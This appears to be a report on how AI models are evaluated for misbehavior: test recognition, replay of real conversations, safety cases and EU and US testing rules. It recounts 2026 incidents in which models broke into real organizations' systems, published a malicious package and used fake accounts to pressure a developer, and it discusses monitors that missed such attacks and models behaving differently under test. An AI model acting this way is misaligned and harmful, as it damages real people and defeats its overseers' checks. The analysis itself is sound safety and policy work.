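Scheming here means covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. The first column overstates the problem somewhat, because the copy was asked a direct question that the model under test may never have considered. The other columns may understate it, since models don't write down everything that affects their answers. The copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Some of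 the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes the model's behavior. OpenAI reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real uses but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99 percent of tests. It will then misbehave in only 0.01 percent of trials, so 3,000 trials have about a 74 percent chance of showing no misbehavior. If they show none, testers using the 3/n bound will report a failure rate below 0.1 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent.

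Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that distinguish a test from real use. This is harder for an agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, because the replay has to reproduce the files and websites the agent would have found. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

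### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude entered the systems of real organizations.

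All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't reach its fictional target, but found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke in and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognized each time that the system was real, and continued.
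- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for code in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.

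The test setting had failed. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, arguing that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident, with stronger hints that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

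Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as the faulty setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise names both operational security and alignment. I think this reading is right, since a cautious person who suspected the target was real would have stopped to ask.

The first search also missed a fourth case, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

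The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident, but it had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose rather than through a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

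In these incidents, Mythos 5 did more harm because it treated the real world as a test. Testers mostly worry about the opposite effect, that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested and make the results too optimistic. If testers know only that a model suspects a test, they therefore can't tell whether the measured failure rate is too low or too high.

They also show how much a failure rate depends on the mix of trials. The three incidents in the first search came from six runs, or about 1 in every 23,500 runs. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the same features as the real incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the search covered several models, but a failure rate can be low on average over many tests and still be very high in one situation. Anthropic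 had never tested the situation in this exercise before release, and its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. More runs of the same exercise can't settle this, because the results would be the same under either explanation.

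### What takes the place of recorded disturbances

After the August 1996 blackout, engineers corrected their grid model by comparing it with recordings. The closest equivalent for AI is a record of what models do in real use. Williams and colleagues used such records to validate their replay method. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and fixed the forecasts before comparing them with measurements from real use.

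Most forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but crude by the standards of grid simulation. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model worked about as well on average. But the replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where behavior had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

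The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues then replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

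Unlike grid engineers, who can't rerun a blackout on the real grid, AI developers can restart the actual model from any point in a recorded incident, as often as they like. Such reruns changed Anthropic's view of the research model that stopped its attack. In most reruns from the same point, the model continued the attack, so it was probably luck that it stopped in the recorded incident.

Records of ordinary use, like recordings of mild grid disturbances, contain few of the severe cases that matter most. Williams and colleagues put their detection limit at about 0.003 percent of conversations. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day could therefore have nearly 3,000 daily cases of something too rare for them to detect. The records also come from the previous model, and people may use a more capable one for different work.

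Outsiders mostly don't have these records. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. So an outside auditor could do a rougher version of the same check, although WildChat will become less representative as it ages.

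### Safety cases

A developer that has test results, monitoring data and containment measures still needs to explain why, together, they justify calling the system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that does this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The evidence can include formal proofs as well as tests and field data, so a developer could use proofs for the software around an agent and tests for the agent itself.

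Suppose a developer claims that an agent will complete a harmful action in no more than one in a million tasks. Tests suggest that the agent attempts a harmful action in one in 10,000 tasks, and that a monitor misses one attempt in 100. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, a much lower rate than either set of tests could show alone. But this works only if the monitor catches real attempts as reliably as it caught those in the tests. If the reasoning that leads the agent to attempt a harmful action also convinces the monitor that the action is acceptable, the monitor might miss half of the attempts, and the rate would be one in 20,000.

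Anthropic found this kind of dependence when it tested its monitors on the 2026 incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behavior reliably. A reviewer who sees the argument written out can ask whether two safeguards share a weakness, which is a good reason to require safety cases even when their evidence is imperfect.

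Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and predictable components, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has changed the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. But it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

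### What the rules require

The European Union has the most explicit testing requirement. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it promise to evaluate a model's abilities and tendencies, limit the risk that it deceives its testers, and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and promise not to proceed if a model fails them. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's obligations on these developers.

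California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and summarize the results when it releases a new frontier model. The law doesn't prescribe a method or a passing score. A developer could in principle rely on a proof, but if it commits to tests in its framework, it must run them.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 make the act largely follow California's approach instead. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

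| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require tests? | Yes, including adversarial tests | It requires a published method of assessing risk | Much the same as California |
| Could a proof replace them? | No, but it could supplement them | In principle | In principle |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

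The EU rule is therefore the closest to TPL-001-5.1, the North American grid standard that requires simulation. The code's preamble allows other methods that achieve equal or better safety, but a developer with a proof would still have to run the tests that Article 55 requires, just as a grid planner with an energy margin still has to simulate.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the European and Californian rules. This framework depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, unlike the company's older Preparedness Framework, which may also define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI says its practices sometimes go beyond the law. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be an example, at least in California, where SB 53 doesn't prohibit the release of a model that does badly on alignment tests.

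### Writing today's tests into law

Regulators are starting to require tests that AI developers were already running, just as grid regulators did with simulation. Song and colleagues noted in 2025 that existing rules and company commitments both required risk assessments, and that important decisions about releasing models depended on those assessments. Developers are also helping to shape future standards. OpenAI says it will work with other companies on industry standards, and wants compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop.

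There is a good case for regulating AI systems by test results. Regulators can't demand proofs that nobody knows how to produce, and waiting for such proofs would leave frontier models with no legal assurance requirements. Tests do find dangerous behavior, as they did in GPT-6.1 Astra. A legal duty to test also protects careful developers from competitors that would save time by skipping tests, and outsiders can challenge the results if they are published.

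The argument against regulating by test results is that a legal requirement can make weak evidence look sufficient. Developers can learn to pass a fixed set of tests, and models can learn to recognize it. Song and colleagues point out that simple design choices can make evaluations of a model's values give very different results, so a regulator that standardizes one design too early may make an arbitrary result the official one. A company that has satisfied the auditor by passing the required tests would have little reason to pay for better evidence, such as a proof or a more realistic test.

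Grid regulators reduced this danger by also requiring planners to check their models against measurements. The EU code comes closest to this requirement, since its signatories promise to monitor models after release and to check that test results hold outside the test. California's law has no equivalent. For most kinds of harm, it requires an incident to be reported only if someone is injured or killed or a catastrophic risk materializes, so it probably didn't require Anthropic to report the PyPI attack.

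Regulators could ask developers to file a forecast of how often each kind of misbehavior will occur before a release, and the measured rate some months later. OpenAI's researchers have already forecast and measured the rates for 20 kinds. Their forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so it would have failed such a check, and a regulator would have known to distrust the next forecast until OpenAI had fixed the replay.
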